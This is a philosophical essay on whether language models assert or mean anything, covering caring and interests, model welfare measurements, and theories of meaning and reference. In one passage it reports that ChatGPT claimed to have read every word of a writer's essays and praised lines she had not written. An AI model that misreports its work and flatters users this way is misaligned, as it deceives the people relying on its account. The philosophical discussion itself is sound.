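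Lemelin explains caring using the work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who used the word *Sorge*, or care, for the basic structure of human life. A person starts from circumstances she didn't choose, is busy with whatever is in front of her, and is always moving toward something she might become. Reading involves the same relation to past, present and future. A reader inherits background knowledge, applies fixed rules and guesses how the story will turn out. Lemelin thinks engineers cannot add these one at a time because each depends on the others.

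Haugeland's account of responsibility brings the argument closer to speech. A research biologist who takes responsibility for her results repeats an experiment when the findings don't fit. In an extreme case, the evidence may count against the whole framework in which she works, and she has to be ready to give it up, even though she might no longer know who she was professionally. Haugeland takes "death" in Heidegger to mean this collapse of a way of life, not the death of the body. Standing by a claim would then mean living in such a way that you could lose your understanding of yourself if the claim were false. Nobody else has to impose this loss, so the biologist could suffer it even if she were the last person alive.

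This explains the hermit better than the account based on sanctions, but the standard seems far too high for ordinary talk. A museum clerk who reads out an opening time does not put her understanding of herself at risk. Lemelin can reply that she has the capacity to do so, although like most people she usually takes things for granted. He still needs to explain why she must be ready to abandon scientific frameworks in order to assert that the museum opens at a certain time on Sunday.

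The rat story also no longer supports the transformative view. It was meant to show what a reader without a self-image would get wrong, but if the machine and the person give the same answers, no answer can be evidence for the view. Lemelin says that language models demonstrate their indifference, and points to a lawsuit over a chatbot's conversations with a teenager who killed himself. But by his own reasoning, a chatbot could respond with perfect tact without caring, so he can't treat bad responses as evidence that chatbots don't care.

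### Living things

Another tradition traces caring back to staying alive. An organism, unlike a stone, lasts only as long as it keeps replacing the matter that makes it up. Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism's existence is therefore always at stake for it, and that some things are good or bad for it whatever anyone else thinks. Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007) with the example of bacteria that swim towards sugar. The sugar is food only because of how the bacteria live. Thompson calls this relation sense-making, and thinks that all meaning begins with it.

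Ezequiel Di Paolo noticed a gap in this account in 2005. If being alive is only a matter of continuing to produce oneself, an organism is either alive or dead, and the account doesn't explain what makes one living state worse than another. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store reaches zero. A cell whose store is at 40 and falling by 5 a minute has eight minutes to live, while one whose store is at 40 and rising is in no danger, yet both are equally alive. Di Paolo argued that things go badly for the first cell, from its own point of view, only if it can detect that its store is falling and do something about it, such as swimming elsewhere. He called this ability adaptivity.

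None of this is true of a language model in ordinary use. The computer that runs it needs electricity, but the model does nothing to secure the supply, and a week without power leaves its weights unchanged. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that such a system can still produce sensible text because much of meaning lies in common patterns of language use. People created these patterns in the course of living and feeling, and a model can capture them statistically without doing either.

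The biological argument has two steps, and one can accept either without the other. The first is that only living things have anything at stake. This is open to doubt, because an engineer could build a machine that had to find its own power and repair its own parts, and researchers have already given artificial networks simulated needs. Jonas's followers may answer that a simulated need isn't a need, but that reply is harder to defend for a robot that really will stop working if it runs out of power.

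*Sense-Making Reconsidered* sets out a dilemma for the argument's second step, that speaking depends on having something at stake. Theorists of embodied cognition long considered the linguistic competence that language models show impossible without the perspective of a living being. Either the models make sense of things without living bodies, or this competence never required sense-making. Durt, Froese and Fuchs's explanation favours the second answer. But if a system can use language competently without sense-making, a theorist who denies that it asserts anything has to say what assertion needs beyond competence, and why only a living thing could supply it.

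In *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher tried to explain every step from cells to conversation. Even if they are right about how language arose, the clerk's metabolism has no obvious bearing on whether she asserts that the museum opens at ten, since she makes the same assertion whether or not she has just eaten.

### Versions aimed at speech

Reto Gubelmann applied a related argument to speech acts in 2024. He argues that using language is nearly always a way of acting, and that acting requires intentions. Following Immanuel Kant, he distinguishes an organism, which maintains itself and has its own purposes, from a mechanism such as a watch, whose purpose comes from its maker. He holds that only autonomous organisms can have intentions, so language models cannot perform speech acts. But he thinks these models are a first step away from mere mechanism, and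 that non-biological agents may one day exist.

A purpose that comes from outside does not necessarily belong to someone else. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd, but a young dog that strains at the lead near a flock wants to herd. Gubelmann needs to show that training leaves a model with no wants, not just that its developers had purposes in training it.

Jacob Browning, who co-edited a book of essays on Haugeland, argued in 2024 that a person must be autonomous, responsive to norms and culpable for what she does, and that solving hard problems is not enough to make something a person. He took the dishonesty, inconsistency and offensiveness of language models as evidence that they are not persons. A human being who contradicts herself in front of others usually minds, because she has a standing among them to protect. Browning's evidence was bound to weaken as developers reduced these faults.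 A model that rarely contradicts itself might still not mind when it does, so the argument depends on his further claim that systems of this design cannot be persons.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, focuses on moral responsibility and hardly mentions interests. He thinks responsibility requires "commitment-bearing agency". Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to take its actions as its own. A thermometer that reads too high is malfunctioning, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken, because the thought means something to her. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. He adds that the randomness in their outputs is no substitute for choice, because it makes the outputs less predictable without making anyone their author.

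Keshet is right about randomness, but few people defend machine agency by appealing to it. Developers can also set a model to pick the most probable token every time, and this would not change the dispute. A more serious problem is Keshet's claim that models learn only by predicting human text and that sampling plays no part in training. This is true only of the first stage, since developers later sample answers from the model and reward some of them. This later training may not produce an agent either, but it weakens an argument based on how models learn. Keshet's other evidence is that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and argue for breaking them in another. A barrister also argues opposing positions for different clients. The difference would have to be that she has a view of her own and the model does not, which is the point in dispute.

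Robert Sparrow argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that we can hold something responsible only if we could punish it, and that nothing counts as punishing a machine that cannot suffer. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. One might want to blame the aircraft, because the programmers could not predict what it would do and the commanding officer did not choose the target. But by Sparrow's argument, we cannot hold the aircraft responsible if it cannot suffer.

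This argument applies to assertion only if a speaker must be a fit target for punishment when it says something false. But holding a speaker to a claim usually means asking for reasons or a retraction, and a speaker can give either without suffering. A visitor who asks the museum clerk how she knows the opening time isn't punishing her. Sparrow's argument is stronger for the bombing of prisoners than for a mistake about opening times, because people who have suffered a grave wrong often want the wrongdoer to suffer too.

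### Felt and functional interests

All of these arguments require that something matter to a speaker, but "matter" can mean at least two things. The speaker may have a felt interest, which depends on experience, as an interest in avoiding pain does. Or it may have a functional interest, which consists in how the speaker works, for example in pursuing certain outcomes, prioritizing some over others and finding new means when the old ones fail. Butlin and Viebahn allow for both, since they mention caring as well as consciousness.

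In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines conscious beings who never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He calls them Vulcans, after the characters in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan geologist who tells a hiker that the bridge is down has surely asserted it. So a speaker does not need to be able to feel good or bad to assert something. An opponent of machine assertion who insists on feeling must instead require consciousness itself, which is different from requiring interests.

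The Vulcan still has goals, so perhaps functional interests are necessary. But they are hard to define without including too much. If having a goal were enough, a thermostat that keeps a room at 21 degrees would have interests, yet opening a window isn't bad for the thermostat. Requiring many goals, priorities among them and the ability to plan would exclude the thermostat, but it may no longer exclude AI systems. Some can now work on a programming task for hours, test their code and try another method when the first one fails. Critics of machine assertion need a kind of caring that assertion requires and chatbots lack, but assertion doesn't seem to require felt caring, and chatbots may have the functional kind.

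Caring may explain why people speak, even if it is not part of what speaking is. In the 1980s, the French neurologist Dominique Laplane described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Left alone, they would sit for hours doing nothing, and some reported that their minds were empty. They showed little concern about this or anything else. Yet they answered questions sensibly and could do well on intelligence tests. If such a patient tells his doctor that it is Tuesday, he is making an assertion, even though his indifference has removed most of his reasons for starting a conversation.

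As a defender of the argument can point out, the patient still feels pain and once cared about many things, so he is not an example of a speaker without interests. But his interest in avoiding pain plays no visible part in his telling the doctor what day it is. If any interest is enough, the defender must explain why an interest unrelated to a claim would make the difference between asserting it and merely producing the words.

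### The game of lacks

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reply to the whole family of arguments at once. They call it the opening move in a "Game of Lacks" when someone says that a language model cannot have some feature because it lacks something the feature requires. They find three such moves in Butlin and Viebahn: assertion requires sanctions, sanctions require that things can be good or bad for the system, and nothing can be good or bad for a system that has no interests.

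One reply is that the condition is not necessary for assertion. The best evidence for this is a person who makes assertions without meeting it. The hermit is a counterexample to the claim that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, but not to the claim that the speaker must have some interests, because every human being has some.

Cappelen and Dever often prefer another reply, which reverses the argument. Suppose detectives have good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and a sceptic objects that the killer must have had a gun and Smith has none. If the sceptic has not searched Smith's house, the detectives may reasonably conclude that Smith has a gun. In the same way, if we can observe that ChatGPT tells people things, and telling requires interests, then ChatGPT has interests.

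The inference is valid, but its force depends on which premise is more secure. Cappelen and Dever are almost as sure that ChatGPT can tell us that Paris is the capital of France as they are that people can, and admit that their confidence in any of their philosophical arguments is "orders of magnitude lower". But Butlin and Viebahn ask whether the chatbot tells anyone anything or only produces a sentence from which people learn, and calling the answer observable does not help a reader who is unsure. The method can also support conclusions far removed from the observation. Cappelen and Dever use it to argue that if desire requires pleasure, language models have pleasure. Someone who accepts that chatbots answer questions could more cautiously conclude that answering questions does not require pleasure.

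Cappelen and Dever also offer direct arguments that language models have aims. Evolution gave the heart the aim of pumping blood by favouring hearts that pumped it, and training could likewise create aims by favouring weights that score well. They suggest that ChatGPT came to aim at truth because the people who wrote its training texts were mostly trying to say true things. But the first stage of training rewards matching the text even where the text is wrong. Later training that rewards correct answers is more likely to create an aim at truth.

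Something can have an aim without having interests. A heart's aim is to pump blood, but a clot that stops it from pumping is bad for the patient, not for the heart. Cappelen and Dever would say that ChatGPT, unlike a heart, is a whole agent with wants, but they infer this from its linguistic behaviour, not from its training history. They hold that how well a creature's life goes depends partly on whether it achieves its goals, and that ChatGPT wants to answer questions. On their view, its "life" would therefore go less well if someone deleted it, trained it on misinformation or asked it hopelessly vague questions. They assume that ChatGPT's goals work like ours unless someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

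To the objection that nothing changes for ChatGPT when it fails, they answer that people's lives can go worse after death if their projects collapse, even though the dead notice nothing. To the objection that its goals came from training, they reply that children also get many of their interests from their parents. To the worry that billions of copies would outweigh humanity, they suggest that things may never go much better or worse for a language model.

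In a later chapter of the same book, adapted from an earlier paper on AI systems with alien concepts, Cappelen and Dever say that familiar AI systems perhaps have "nothing like desires". They may have changed their minds since writing the paper, but the passage suggests that the existence of these wants is less obvious than the main argument requires.

Retraining raises a harder problem. Suppose developers retrain ChatGPT to prefer silence, and it learns to stay silent. It is then doing well by its new goal. Cappelen and Dever can say it is doing badly only if the old goal still counts, as a dead person's projects may. But then something must have had the old goal, and "ChatGPT" could refer to more than one candidate.

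### What would have the interest?

One candidate for the speaker is the set of trained weights, which a company may run on thousands of machines at once. Another is a single conversation, meaning the text so far and the computation that continues it. The third is the character that the model presents, such as a polite assistant with a name and settled opinions. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds recommended in 2023 thinking of chatbots as playing roles, since the same weights can produce a pirate as well as an assistant. In "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025), David Chalmers favoured something closer to the conversation, a connected thread of exchanges that can move from one machine to another.

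Cappelen and Dever's examples of goals belong to different candidates. A lasting tendency to answer questions is a feature of the weights. ChatGPT can adopt the goal of winning a particular chess game when a user asks it to choose between playing to win and playing to lose, but that goal exists only in that conversation. When they asked Claude what else it wanted, the character answered, listing wants such as understanding people and correcting its own mistakes. Possible harms also affect the candidates differently.

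| Event | Trained weights | One running conversation | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the model | The numbers change, but a copy of the old ones usually survives | Nothing happens unless the conversation continues on the new weights | It may keep its name and change its habits, or disappear |
| Developers delete every copy of the weights | They are gone | It can't continue as before, though the text may survive | Another model could be trained to play it |
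| A user closes the conversation for good | Nothing happens | It ends | It carries on elsewhere |
| The public stops trusting the chatbot | Nothing happens until the developer responds | Nothing happens unless someone mentions it there | Its name carries the bad reputation |

Suppose that the visitor who found the museum shut posts a screenshot and thousands of people stop believing the chatbot. The character's name loses credibility, but the conversation that produced the false sentence is already over and can't be affected, and the weights change months later, if at all. When the clerk gives a wrong time, the same person says it, loses people's trust and learns to be more careful. Even if the character, the conversation and the weights all have interests, a penalty for a chatbot's statement can fall on one of them when the statement came from another.

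The assistant character seems to be what has the reputation, but a character can have a reputation even if losing it would harm no one. Sherlock Holmes would not be worse off if a new story made him a fraud. The assistant differs from Holmes because training makes its habits a stable feature of the model's weights, which affect real people. One could therefore say that any interests belong to the weights, to the extent that they produce the character. Another view is that each conversation has its own interests, and it is hard to see what could decide between the two.

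None of the candidates is much like Haugeland's enduring whole. The weights last but don't store what the model has said to anyone, and a conversation, which does have a record, may be over in ten minutes. Developers have begun to change this by giving assistants memories that link one conversation to the next, so if the lack of a lasting self is the obstacle, it is partly a result of product design.

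### Preferences and welfare

Researchers have recently begun to measure what models prefer. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a standard statistical model of choice, which gives each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

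where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose A half the time. If A's average is higher by 1 and the variances add up to 1, it should choose A about 84 per cent of the time. The choices of more capable models fitted such a pattern better, which means that they were more consistent with a single ranking.

In 2025, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung tested whether language models' stated preferences matched their behaviour. They asked models which topics they preferred, then let them move around a virtual environment and choose among topics, sometimes with penalties or rewards attached. Stated preferences often matched choices, though more closely in some models than in others. But when the researchers gave the models a welfare questionnaire designed for people, rewording the prompts without changing their meaning changed the answers. Tagliabue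 and Dung were uncertain whether they had measured welfare at all.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has gone further than other developers in acting on the possibility that models have interests. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that the model tended to avoid harmful tasks when offered a choice and showed patterns of apparent distress when users kept asking for harmful content. In August 2025 it gave the model the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, though it said it was highly uncertain whether Claude had any moral status. In November it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. If models have interests, those interests might belong to the instance in a single conversation, which the ability to end it protects, or to the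 weights, which storage protects. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that companies should avoid building systems that seem conscious, because people will start to campaign for the systems' rights without good evidence that the systems have experiences.

The experiments are evidence that some models choose consistently, but it takes a further argument to show that getting what they choose is good for them. A chess program consistently prefers winning to losing, yet few people think losing is bad for it. Consistent choices are relevant to welfare only if they express desires or have feelings behind them, depending on whether welfare is a matter of satisfying desires or of feeling. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, whom Cappelen and Dever cite, examine such theories and conclude tentatively that some AI systems may already have wellbeing or soon will.

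Models' statements about themselves are even weaker evidence. Human writing is full of people describing what they want and fear, so a model trained on it would probably produce such descriptions whether or not it wanted anything. Developers also train models in how to talk about their own feelings, so a model's denials that it has any may result from that training.

Most of these tests measure what a model would rather do or talk about. For a speaker, a preference for having said something true would be more relevant. An experimenter could test for it by letting a model discover that it gave the visitor the wrong opening time, then seeing whether it would give up a reward to send him a correction. The hermit would shout after the hiker if she remembered that the bridge was open after all. A model that corrected itself this way would be treating the truth of its statement as a goal, though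 it could do so without being any worse off when it failed.

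## Whether words can have meaning when no one is committed to them

An actor who says "The museum opens at ten on Sunday" on stage is not committed to the claim, but she knows what the words mean and uses them on purpose. A chatbot may do neither, and if it has no intentions, its sentence might be only a meaningless pattern that English speakers can read. In that case, a visitor who found the museum shut could not complain that the answer was false, because a meaningless pattern is neither true nor false.

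Hilary Putnam gave the standard philosophical example of such a pattern in 1981. An ant crawling across sand leaves a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not drawn him, however good the likeness. An ant could also leave a trail in the shape of the museum sentence, and the trail would not be about any museum. Anyone who thinks that chatbots' sentences have meaning has to explain how those sentences differ from the ant's trail.

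### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models have no such intentions.

Their case for the first claim starts with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think she still said something false, because she meant the animal. The museum sentence is also ambiguous. It could give the usual Sunday hours or announce that a new museum will open for the first time this Sunday. A ticket clerk who says it means one or the other. If a chatbot means neither, then on this account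 neither reading is correct.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to all words. Marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and a given string would mean different things in infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Toronto but may be about the trunk of a car in London, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, though not necessarily consciously. When Sita says "bat", she means the animal if her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the sports equipment, explains why she said it.

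They give several reasons to think that a language model has nothing comparable. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which often do not match words, and gives each token a number. The letters "bat" get the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. The network then works on lists of numbers, and a similar network could work on numbers that represent amino acids or the brain activity of a fish. Since training rewards the model for predicting tokens, any intentions it had would be about tokens.

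The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of a model's processing. As the model processes a passage, it recomputes the numbers for each word from the words around it, so "bat" near "cave" ends up with different numbers from "bat" near "wicket". Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, cite studies in which these numbers separated the senses of a word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that numbers, like marks, are open to many interpretations. But the firing of neurons in Sita's brain is also open to many interpretations, and something must make one pattern of firing her concept of the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would need to show that the model lacks this.

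Stakes play no part in this argument, unless only something that cares how things turn out can intend anything.

### Borrowed reference

People often refer to things they know almost nothing about. Saul Kripke explained this by chains of use. Someone names a baby, others pick up the name, and a later speaker can refer to that person because the name was passed down to her from the original naming. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in 2024. In a version of their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when it was Gödel who proved it. Although she has no other beliefs about Peano, she says something false about him when she repeats the claim. Mandelkern and Linzen think a language model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it learned from words that people had already used meaningfully.

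Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name requires an intention too. Kripke himself required the hearer to intend to use the name with the same reference as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

In "Babbling stochastic parrots?", Steffen Koch argues that a language model's design can replace the intention that keeps a name attached to the same thing as it passes from speaker to speaker. Developers build language models to apply words as the training texts do, and Koch thinks this has the same effect.

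In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green accepts Koch's conclusion but not his argument. Koch says that models use words "in just the same way" as their training texts do. Green doubts this because those texts include people describing a beach ball in front of them, which a model that handles only text cannot do. Koch may not need so strong a claim, since Lucy and Peano's colleagues used Peano's name in very different ways and still referred to the same man. Green's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that Koch's argument covers names and words for kinds of things, but "if" and "and" did not get their meanings from someone naming something.

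Green relies instead on the phatic act, the least demanding part of J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts. A speaker performs one by producing words as words of a language, in keeping with its grammar, whether or not she understands them. Green imagines saying the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb. He would have uttered a sentence which means that the dog barks, and it could be true without his knowing what he had said. Dust that settled on a worktop in the shape of the same letters would not form words, because grammar had no influence on how it fell. Grammar strongly influences what a language model produces, so Green concludes that the outputs are words with their usual meanings. He takes no position on whether the model understands or asserts them.

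The chatbot is sensitive to grammar and the ant is not, but this sensitivity may not be what gives words their meaning. A photocopier has no sensitivity to grammar, yet a photocopied page is meaningful. If a program followed the grammar of an invented language that nobody had ever used, its strings would mean nothing. The words in the photocopy and in the chatbot's sentence come from people who used them.

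In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think that a system's history can give its outputs content even if the system has no intentions. They imagine that a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit has given her a score of 550, and she asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The calculations alone don't make it one, since the same program could have ended up estimating people's political affiliation if its developers had used other training data. On their view, the score can be about creditworthiness because the developers trained the program on millions of old cases and adjusted it to bring its scores closer to those of human credit assessors. For names, they propose that a system can denote the dominant causal source of the information it received in training.

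Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, so if a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, a message telling some other Muhammad his credit score would be about the boxer. This assumes that a model handles a name the same way in every context, which is doubtful for the reason given above for "bat". Their more serious objection is that everything has causes, but most effects do not represent their causes. A footprint, for example, has a dominant causal source but does not name the person who left it.

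Other theorists look for meaning inside the system. Conceptual role theories hold that a word's meaning depends on how someone reasons with it, and Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models could acquire meanings in this way. A person who means *and* by "and" will infer "A and B" from A together with B, and will infer either of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that a model may follow this pattern. But an electronic AND-gate also follows it, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high, and it isn't expressing a conjunction. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B can be true or false, and they think a model's outputs cannot be. This part of their reply assumes their original argument works. Still, the AND-gate shows that a pattern of inference can have many interpretations, so conceptual role alone may not connect the word "museum"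 with museums.

### Why people learn from the outputs

If chatbots' outputs mean nothing, it is puzzling that people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers in effect pretend a competent English speaker produced the text, and they call the meaning readers supply this way "ersatz meaning". For example, a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and the chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal that can. The user takes "bat" to stand for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and obviously false. He is right to choose the reading he is likely to learn most from, although on their view no reading is correct.

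A reader can learn truths from a chatbot by pretending that a competent speaker wrote its output. This works because people wrote the training texts to say things, many of which were true. If ants' trails happened to form English sentences, a reader who pretended the same about them would learn truths only by luck. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald therefore compare language models to copying devices, whose outputs derive their meaning from the originals.

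Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the machine preserves what Rachel Carson wrote. But they argue that a language model does not preserve meaning, because it responds only to statistical patterns that go along with meaning. Suppose people had spoken English*, a language with English grammar but very different meanings, and had produced texts with the same statistics. Training on those texts would have given the model the same weights and the same outputs.

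A photocopier would make the same copies whatever the words meant, since it responds only to dark and light patches on the page. Putnam argued in the 1970s that two people who are alike inside can mean different things by "water" if their surroundings contain different liquids. On that view, two identical models could produce sentences with different meanings in communities that use the words differently.

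A more important difference is that a photocopier reproduces a text somebody wrote, whereas a chatbot may write a sentence about a particular museum that nobody has written before. Copying could explain why the individual words have meanings, but not why the new sentence does. The usual explanation is that a language's grammar determines what a sentence means from the meanings of its words.

### Words in a public language

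Stone and Stojnić defend an account of this kind, and they think it is also right for human speakers. A quiz contestant intends to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but she slips and says, "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She does not intend to use the word "rats", but she does use it, and it means rats, so what she says is false and she loses the point.

In another example, a doctor wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points to Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." His watch stopped at four, an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven and can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, even though he never intended what he told the nurse to do.

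Stone and Stojnić draw on psychological models of speech to explain which word a person has used. In these models, what a speaker wants to say activates related entries in her mental store of words. The entries compete, and the most active one shapes the sounds she makes. Which word she has used depends on that entry and its origin. For example, the "racket" used in tennis goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the "racket" that means noise began as an imitation of the sound. They argue that training gives a language model similar entries, which descend from people's use of the words. Waves that happened to leave the letters of a word in the sand would have no such connection to the word.

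This account is more similar to the appeal to intentions than it seems. On both, Sita spoke falsely because something in her mind to do with the animal led her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye would call it an implicit intention, and Stone and Stojnić would call it the selection of an entry. They disagree about whether anything inside a language model plays the same role, which researchers can partly investigate by experiment.

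Words like "she" raise a further difficulty, because their standing meaning doesn't settle whom they refer to. Stone and Stojnić think that rules of discourse do. People find something wrong with "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The parallel between the clauses makes "her" refer to Reagan, and this reading persists even when the hearer knows the speaker meant Thatcher. If similar rules cover other expressions, "the museum" in a chatbot's answer refers to the museum the visitor asked about. It is harder to believe that such rules cover every expression. A babysitter who says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old boy who measures 130 centimetres is right if she is comparing him with other boys his age, but the earlier conversation may not show that she is.

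Stone and Stojnić call meaning "a low bar". When Claude outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain", they claim that the sentence is true, but they don't claim that Claude means or asserts it. They point out that critics of chatbots must grant the outputs at least this much meaning. In 2025, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. Its replies included claims to have read every word and praise for lines she had not written. If its outputs were meaningless, those claims were not false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that they were false on the reading Guinzburg naturally gave them. But if ersatz meaning is enough to make a chatbot's outputs false, it is hard to see what practical difference the lack of genuine meaning makes.

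### Signals with a job

A causal history doesn't by itself explain how anything can be false. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but an extra ring grown in an unusual year is not a false statement. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argued that a signal can be false only if it has a function that it can fail to perform, and that it gets this function from a history in which performing it brought success.

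One of Millikan's examples is the beaver, which slaps the water with its tail when it senses danger and so sends other beavers diving for safety. A slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Suppose nine slaps in ten are mistaken, each dive takes 1 unit of feeding time, and ignoring a real predator does as much harm as losing 50 units. A beaver that dives at all ten slaps loses 10 units, while one that ignores them all loses the equivalent of 50. The rare slaps that coincided with danger therefore explain why beavers still slap and dive.

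This theory does make meaning depend on the harmful consequences of error, but those consequences fell on earlier beavers. A zoo beaver that slaps the water still signals danger, and the signal is false even though no predator could ever reach the animals. The consequences don't have to involve suffering either, since it is enough that some variants left more copies than others.

Millikan thinks that words have histories like this too. People keep using "ten" for ten because it has often helped speakers and hearers get what they wanted, such as arriving when the doors were open. If the "ten" in a chatbot's answer is a copy of that word, it has the same job, which the word acquired through people's successes and failures. On this view, the sentence could have a meaning even if no state inside the chatbot represented anything.

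In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that an internal state comes to represent something when learning gives it control over an animal's behavior because of what it indicates. For example, a bird that eats a monarch butterfly suffers from its own mistake by getting sick, and later refuses a viceroy, which looks similar but is harmless.

Training changes a model's internal states because of how they affect its answers, so it could plausibly give those states functions. But the first stage of training rewards a model for matching text even when the text is false, so those functions may concern only text.

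In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. They argue that the kind that matters for meaning is whatever makes an internal state about something in the world. A camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for it, because a picture is only more data unless the states that process it have the function of tracking what it shows. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can give states this function, because people judging a model's answers favour those that fit the world, and training therefore favours the states that help produce them.

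An answer about the visitor's museum may have meaning even if no rater ever scored an answer about that museum. A honeybee's dance can likewise mean the way to a meadow that no other bee has visited, because the same rule connects angles with directions in every dance. The raters' ignorance is a more serious problem, because the states that training favours may have the function of tracking what raters believe rather than what is true.

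Dretske found a similar uncertainty in nature. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards the low-oxygen water they need. A bar magnet held nearby can send them up into water that kills them. We can say that the magnets misrepresented where the safe water is, or that they correctly represented the direction of the magnetic field. The bacteria's history fits both descriptions. The case that a system's job involves the world is clearest when something other than opinion determines whether it succeeded, such as a program that checks whether code runs.

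Text prediction may also favour states that track more than text. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They found internal states that corresponded to the positions of the pieces, and when they altered those states, the model predicted different moves. Tracking the board improved the model's predictions, so Millikan or Dretske would have some reason to say that this was the states' function.

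### Taking part in norms

Schlangen (2022), in *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, argues that using language meaningfully takes more than getting words right, however often. A program that outputs "There is a tiger" whenever it receives a picture of a tiger conforms to a norm, whereas a person who says the same thing participates in the norm, meaning that she can treat it as a reason. If someone objects that the animal is a leopard, she can point out its stripes. She can also dispute the norm itself. In 1893, such a dispute led the US Supreme Court to rule that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. People learn to participate in norms early. Schlangen cites a study in which about half of the attempts at speech by children aged 12 to 18 months led to a correction or clarification.

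Schlangen was writing about models like GPT-3. When he held two objects up to the screen and asked which was green, the model repeated a remark about green being refreshing. Chatbots now accept pictures, and they usually give reasons or correct themselves when a user objects. Whether this counts as participation is much the same question as whether a chatbot keeps score in Brandom's sense. Schlangen also says that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of its commitments, so whoever deploys it must take them on. But this claim is about who is bound, and a caption that calls a leopard a tiger is wrong by a public standard whether or not the program that wrote it can suffer for the mistake.

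Sambrotta (2023) argues in *If God Looked Into AIs* that nothing can be a language user unless it can be sanctioned. He holds that a word's meaning is its role in inference, and that rules give words those roles. In his view, having the right internal states is not enough for following a rule, because an inner statement of the rule would start the same regress that Brandom set out to avoid. He concludes that a rule-follower must be something that others can hold responsible and train by sanctioning its mistakes. He argues that today's systems do not qualify because they cannot "appreciate such responses as punishment or reward".

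Sambrotta holds that a system can follow rules only if it can learn from its mistakes, which language models do in training, and can suffer or enjoy the response. He does not explain why a system that learned without suffering or enjoyment could not follow a rule. His conclusion is also about the chatbot, not its sentences. A station display that reads "Next train 10.14" follows no rules in his sense, but travellers can still find that it is false. One could reply that the engineers who designed the display's messages gave them their meaning, whereas nobody designed the chatbot's sentence about the museum. But the engineers did not invent the word "train" or the rules for using it. Other people established those rules and maintain them, and the same is true of "museum".

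### Respect and knowledge of meaning

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari gives vulnerability a more direct role in knowledge of meaning. He uses "assertion" for the kind of speech by which people pass on knowledge when a conversation goes well. Such speech requires what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. A clerk shows discursive respect if she takes care to get the opening time right because the visitor needs to know it.

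Almotahari argues that discursive respect in a joint activity calls for respect in return, because people who benefit from someone's cooperation and offer none are freeloading. A visitor who walks off while a clerk is in mid-sentence owes her an apology or an explanation, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes its window while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the visitor and therefore asserted nothing.

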